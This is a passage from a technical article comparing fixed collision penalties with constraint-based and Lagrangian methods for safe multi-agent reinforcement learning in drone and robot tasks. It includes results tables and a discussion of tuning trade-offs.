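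Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL against fixed penalties of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 and against three versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian. They used eight tasks, including a corridor too narrow for two agents to pass side by side, with three goals at the far end.

| Method | Safety | Task cost | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.02 | frequent violations | generally low | one agent stays behind |
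| Penalty of 0.5 | about as safe as Def-MARL | high | agents ignore the goals |
| Multiplier starting at 1 | frequent violations | generally low | one agent stays behind |
| Multiplier starting at 5 | about as safe as Def-MARL | high | agents ignore the goals |
| Def-MARL | near 100% | low | agents reach all three goals |

The size of the penalties helps explain this pattern. A team whose agents average one unit of distance from their goals loses about 0.011 points per step. At a penalty weight of 0.02, contact subtracts at least another 0.01 points per step, which is about the same. At a weight of 0.5, it subtracts at least 0.25, about what the team would lose over 23 steps at that distance. The agents that ignore their goals are another case of freezing.

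Def-MARL also beat two conventional planners on real drones. It succeeded in all 16 attempts at the corridor with three drones. A planner on each drone succeeded in 62.5% of attempts, and a single central planner never succeeded, because it sent only the closest drone through.

### How far these comparisons go

In both sets of experiments, the fixed-penalty agents were penalized only when they broke a constraint, whereas DGPPO and Def-MARL learned from a distance measure that changes continuously as agents approach each other. None of the baselines had a proximity penalty, so part of the improvement may come from the denser signal.

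Zhang and colleagues partly tested this by training multipliers on the same safety value that Def-MARL uses, in a task where each agent has its own goal. With a step size of 0.1 for λ, the agents were unsafe. With 0.2 or 0.3, training was unstable and the final cost was much higher than Def-MARL's. λ kept rising throughout, as expected from the argument about a limit of zero. The denser signal alone was therefore not enough to make the multiplier work, but nobody tried that signal with a fixed penalty.

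The results are also less impressive in a harder task, where drones carry a load together on cables. Choi, So and colleagues (2026), whose group overlaps with the one that developed DGPPO, used it for this task in *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*. In simulation, a fixed penalty of 0.5 matched DGPPO overall, but DGPPO did better when the load had to end up within 10 centimetres of its target, succeeding 84% of the time compared with 59% for the penalty.

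With five drones, DGPPO's safety rate was 76.2%, and it fell to 52.6% when the researchers added strong noise to the distance sensors. Straying too far from a drone's place around the load also counted as a violation, so not every violation was a collision. Still, including a constraint in the training objective does not ensure that the trained agents meet it.

### The debate over penalties and constraints

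Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. The paper is about deep learning as a whole, and its examples do not involve agents.

They argue that sometimes no fixed penalty, whatever its size, gives the right answer. In their example, the goal is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = 0.52. With a fixed penalty c, the goal becomes minimizing cos x + c sin x, whose lowest point is at π/2 for any c below 1 and at 0 for any c above 1. The solution therefore jumps from ignoring the limit to staying further below it than necessary, like the agent that could not learn to take a risk exactly 10% of the time. A multiplier with damped updates finds 0.52.

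Penalties are also hard to tune, because a designer cannot tell from a weight what level of the penalized quantity it will produce. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 hit it. The classifier was then 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

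Their other objection is about accountability. Anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit of one collision per million kilometres, and raising that limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty from 10 to 8 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues also list counterarguments to using constraints. A penalty often gives acceptable results with moderate tuning, and constrained training can oscillate or diverge. Meeting a limit during training also does not guarantee meeting it afterwards, though this is also true of training with penalties.

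The case for replacing a collision penalty with a constraint depends largely on whether the collision limit is zero. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that apply only to violations from their argument against fixed penalties. An ordinary collision penalty qualifies when the limit is zero, because every collision is then a violation, and the single-agent theory shows that a finite penalty can make the best policy safe. *CSPO* (2026) confirms that some penalties of this kind can match the constrained solution exactly under certain conditions, though often only with large weights. The argument for a multiplier is therefore strongest when the designer accepts some collisions, and weakest when the limit is zero and the multiplier can only grow.

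Recent comparisons have found no method that is best on every task. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested seven safety methods on eight tasks with a single simulated robot, usually with ten training runs each. The methods included a plain fixed penalty, multipliers, barriers on the size of each update and a penalty that grows after violations.

Some methods combine the two approaches. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses a multiplier and also penalizes the square of the constraint violation. This penalty steadies the multiplier, but its weight is another setting to choose, and too large a weight makes the problem ill-conditioned.

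### What the designer still chooses

With a constraint, the designer must decide whether the collision limit applies to the average episode, each agent or every state, instead of choosing a penalty. A limit on an average also needs a number that the designer can justify.

The cost signal determines what the agents treat as unsafe. A collision count still doesn't measure how severe the collisions are, and the distance measure h still doesn't capture whether two agents are approaching each other.

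The safety margin allows for errors in the learned networks. In Def-MARL, an agent accepts a budget only if its predicted safety value is below zero by at least a set amount, ξ. Zhang and colleagues varied ξ for three agents forming a line:

| Margin ξ | Safety rate | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 0.127 |

Gaining the last 6.6 percentage points of safety raised the task cost by about 25%. Tuning a penalty weight involves the same kind of trade-off, but here every setting gave a usable policy.

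The algorithms also have their own settings. Def-MARL requires a maximum budget for training, which the researchers calculated from the worst plausible task cost. Halving this maximum or raising it by half made little difference. Cutting it to a quarter lowered the safety rate from 99.0% to 93.8%, and doubling it raised the task cost by about 40%.

Multipliers need a step size and often a ceiling. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that results depend heavily on the step size and recommended one much smaller than the policy's. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains single agents, learns its penalty but first searched over fixed penalties to set the ceiling. It tested eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 in each environment and kept the largest value up to which agents still earned more than 75%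 of their unpenalized return. The ceiling ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments.
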